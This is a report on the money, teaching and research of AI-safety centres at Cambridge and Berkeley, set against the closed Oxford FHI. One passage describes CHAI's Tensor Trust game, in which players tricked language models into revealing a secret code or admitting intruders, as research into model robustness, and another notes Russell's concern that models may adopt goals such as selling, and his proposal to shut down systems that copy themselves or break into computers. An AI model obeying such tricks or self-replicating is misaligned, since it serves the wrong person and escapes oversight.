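CFI began teaching before CSER did. By November 2023 its part-time master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year, according to Dorian Peters, an associate director. Its students included senior people from most of the large technology companies, as well as lawyers, journalists, artists and National Health Service staff. CFI had also just started a one-year, full-time master's degree (MPhil) in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CSER followed with its MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, and ITH now offers doctorates too.

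Teaching gives a centre income that does not depend on a donor. A hypothetical course with 25 students paying £15,000 each would bring in £375,000 before the university took its share, and could do so every year, whereas CSER could spend FLI's $1 million only once. A department can also more easily justify a long-term post if its holder teaches a course that students pay for.

The Institute for Technology and Humanity has used this argument to recruit. According to one of its news items, six new faculty members joined the three centres in one round, all of whom were to teach that year. In May 2026, its *Academic staff* page listed an associate professor who directs CFI's MPhil and several assistant professors in subjects such as law and ethical design.

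A professor's title does not always mean a permanent job. CSER advertised for an assistant professor to start by September 2026, with funding for only three years "in the first instance", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*. Avin's title changed from senior research associate to assistant research professor between January 2025 and May 2026, but this is little indication of how long his funding will last. The Cambridge centres have come closer to permanent posts than FHI did, but some of the new staff still depend on time-limited funding.

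Teaching would also take time from research, because the new assistant professor would have to design modules, mark work, interview applicants and sit on committees. In 2021, Ó hÉigeartaigh had told CSER's anniversary panel that writing and teaching would compete with efforts to influence policy. The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience also has to attract students every year. If applications fell sharply, CSER would lose income and its main argument for a permanent director.

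### After the Leverhulme grant

CFI's ten-year Leverhulme Trust grant was due to end in about 2026, and the Trust does not normally renew such grants. Fully replacing the grant would take about £1 million a year, and the university does not appear to have announced a single award of that size.

CFI instead seems to be drawing its income from several sources. It receives course fees, and one of its researchers holds a Future Leaders Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. In September 2026 the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* also invited donations and partnerships with companies. Such partnerships could support useful work, since firms have data and systems that academics lack. But a centre that studies whether AI companies behave responsibly would find it harder to convince critics of its independence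 if those companies paid its staff.

The university's fundraising page lists the partner branches at Imperial College London and Berkeley but no longer lists the one at Oxford, which FHI had led.

By May 2026 Cave had become CFI's academic director and Rachel Adams its executive director. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fair access to AI and its benefits. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams* quotes her as wanting AI's future to be "shaped in the public interest".

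### What the Cambridge centres study now

CSER paid little attention to volcanoes in its early years, but one of its best-known works in 2022 was a paper urging governments to prepare for huge eruptions. An eruption could cause a catastrophe without killing many people directly, by cutting undersea cables or shipping routes that much of the world depends on. CSER's researchers later studied the effects of eruptions on global communications.

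Another of the 24 publications that FLI credits to CSER in 2022 called for research on the worst possible outcomes of climate change. Martin Rees had argued at the anniversary panel that some climate scenarios may have less than a 5% chance of happening but do twenty times as much harm as the likely ones. A 5% chance of twenty times the harm has the same expected harm as the likely outcome happening for certain, so a study that covers only the likely outcomes could miss half the total. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure such small probabilities well.

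By 2026 CSER also had public money, though two public funders had rejected its applications in its first years. It was recruiting for Evidence Exchange, a large UKRI programme to help civil servants find and use academic research, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026). The programme is about government's use of evidence in general so, like FHI's work for insurers, it pays salaries for research that is related to the centre's main subject but outside it.

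In May 2026 Cambridge also helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* connects the course with the new director. CFI's subjects now include the nature of intelligence, machine consciousness, automated warfare, feminist approaches to AI and AI's effects on democracy. In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity reported that CFI members had taken part in an EU scientific panel. CFI's programme is even broader than it was in 2016, and the old objection that it spreads few people over many subjects still applies.

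### CHAI's money and its tenth workshop

Stuart Russell has led CHAI since 2016, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director for much of that time. The centre remained heavily dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had given it over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to CHAI's entry on the EA Forum. The entry also lists just under $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money listed, though the entry leaves out government grants and some private donors.

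The founding grant made up $5.6 million of the total. Most of the rest came in January 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave about $11.4 million over five years, or roughly $2.3 million a year, about twice the yearly value of the first grant. The 2021 grant was due to run out in early 2026, at about the same time as CHAI's share of the Leverhulme money, and CHAI does not appear to have announced a replacement of similar size for either.

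CHAI's annual workshop has grown much faster than the centre's income. The first, in 2017, had 30 participants. For the tenth, on 4–7 June 2026, CHAI planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to Asilomar in California, according to *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The discussions were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

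CHAI also changed how people could attend. In the early years, most guests came on the recommendation of past guests. For 2026, anyone could submit a summary of their research, and CHAI guaranteed a place to the presenter of each poster it accepted. This gave students who knew nobody at the centre a way to attend.

### CHAI's research after language models

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, CHAI's researchers kept working on assistance games, and several also began looking for faults in the language models people were using.

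In 2023, Sam Toyer, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at CHAI and elsewhere released an online game called Tensor Trust. Each player told a language model to guard an imaginary bank account and admit only someone who typed a secret code. Other players then tried to trick the model into letting them in or revealing the code. They produced more than 100,000 attacks, which the researchers used to test how well different models resist such tricks. Some of the players' strategies also worked on real products. Unlike theoretical work on assistance games, which concerns how an ideal machine should treat instructions, Tensor Trust showed how easily existing models could be made to follow instructions from the wrong person.

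CHAI's 2026 call for posters gives a rough idea of its interests. It listed "LLM [large language model] safety and guardrails" near the top and included structured safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Assistance games, formal verification and probabilistic programming were still on the list. Formal verification means mathematically proving that a program does what it should. In probabilistic programming, engineers write explicit models of an uncertain world that other people can inspect. Both reflect Russell's older hope of building AI whose behaviour people can prove things about, but current language models are very hard to analyse in this way.

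Russell has also extended his point about the coffee robot, which should not want coffee for itself, to language models. A language model learns by imitating what people write, and people write with goals such as selling something or winning an argument. Russell argues that the model may pick up those goals and pursue them for itself. This is a reason to check whether models have such goals, but a model can also imitate a salesman's style without having a lasting goal of selling.

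### Russell in public policy

Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI in 2021. In 2023 he signed FLI's open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not do so.

In July 2023 Stuart Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks. Russell wanted a regulator that could remove unsafe systems from the market. He proposed that people should have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and that systems should be shut down if they copied themselves or broke into other computers. Such rules are easier to write than a general duty to be "safe", because an inspector can say what would count as a breach. But a developer may be unable to prove that its model will never do these things, and Russell considered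 that a reason not to release it.

Congress did not pass Russell's proposals. The European Commission had already proposed in 2021, before he testified, that people should know when they are talking to a machine. Russell later became president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Through the association, researchers can speak jointly on policy without depending on CHAI or Berkeley.

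### Why these three survived

| | FHI | CSER | CFI | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy | CRASSH, then ITH | CRASSH, then ITH | Computer science |
| Main funders | Martin School, later Open Philanthropy | Several trusts, foundations and donors | Leverhulme Trust | Open Philanthropy |
| Teaching | No degrees of its own | MPhil, new in 2024 | Master's courses since about 2020 | Doctoral students of its professors |
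| Relations with the host | Conflict, then a freeze in 2020 | No public conflict | No public conflict | Founders belong to the faculty |

The host is the most plausible explanation, because the ways it mattered are documented. FHI depended on a philosophy office for every appointment and shrank after that office stopped making them. CRASSH existed to support work across disciplines, and ITH has its own administrators. CHAI's research is computer science, so its department can judge a new recruit by ordinary standards. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same Oxford faculty as FHI, closed in 2025. This fits the explanation, though the institute may have closed for other reasons.

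Having many funders does little to explain why CSER, CFI and CHAI survived and FHI did not. CSER had a wide range of funders, but CFI relied mainly on a single grant for a decade, and CHAI mainly on a single donor. FHI had a large grant that it could not spend, and more donors would not have helped it because its faculty had forbidden it to raise money.

Course fees cannot have kept either CFI or CSER open in its early years, because CFI's first course began at roughly the time of FHI's freeze and CSER had no degree of its own for more than ten years. Fees may matter more from now on. CHAI is protected differently, because Berkeley pays its professors to teach whether or not the centre has a grant. If all of CHAI's outside money ended, Russell and his colleagues could still supervise students and call themselves a centre. CSER would probably have to close if it lost its outside money, so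 survival is an easier test for CHAI.

Good relations with the host university look important, but the evidence is uneven. FHI's former staff have described their quarrels with Oxford in detail, partly because they no longer risked offending their employer. Staff at Cambridge and Berkeley still face that risk, and they may have had disputes that nobody has made public.

Other explanations for why only FHI closed are speculative. FHI had one director for 19 years while CSER had several, but CHAI has also had only one leader. FHI grew to about 40 people and CSER stayed at half that size, which may have made CSER less of a burden. Because only one of the four centres closed, anything true only of FHI, including its location in Oxford, will seem to explain the closure.

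### Beside the companies and governments

In January 2025 CSER listed 18 full-time staff, of whom ten were researchers and the rest managed or administered the centre. The 18 included four people from its early years: Avin, Simon Beard, Haydn Belfield and Lalitha Sundaram. In June 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page had 53 entries for all three Cambridge centres, including support staff, but it omitted many of CSER's researchers. CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students in 2022.

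In April 2023 Britain announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute that November, ten times what CFI received for its first decade. The institute can also test some companies' models before release, which an academic centre can do only if a company invites it.

AI companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so computing power may be a better way to compare them with the university centres. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a safety team co-led by Jan Leike. No university centre could have offered nearly as much. Former employees later told Fortune magazine that the team never received the full amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

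The difference in pay between academic centres and AI companies affects who applies to the centres. CSER's research post on Evidence Exchange paid between £31,236 and £46,049 in 2026. It was a junior job, but AI companies commonly offer experienced safety researchers several times the top of that range.
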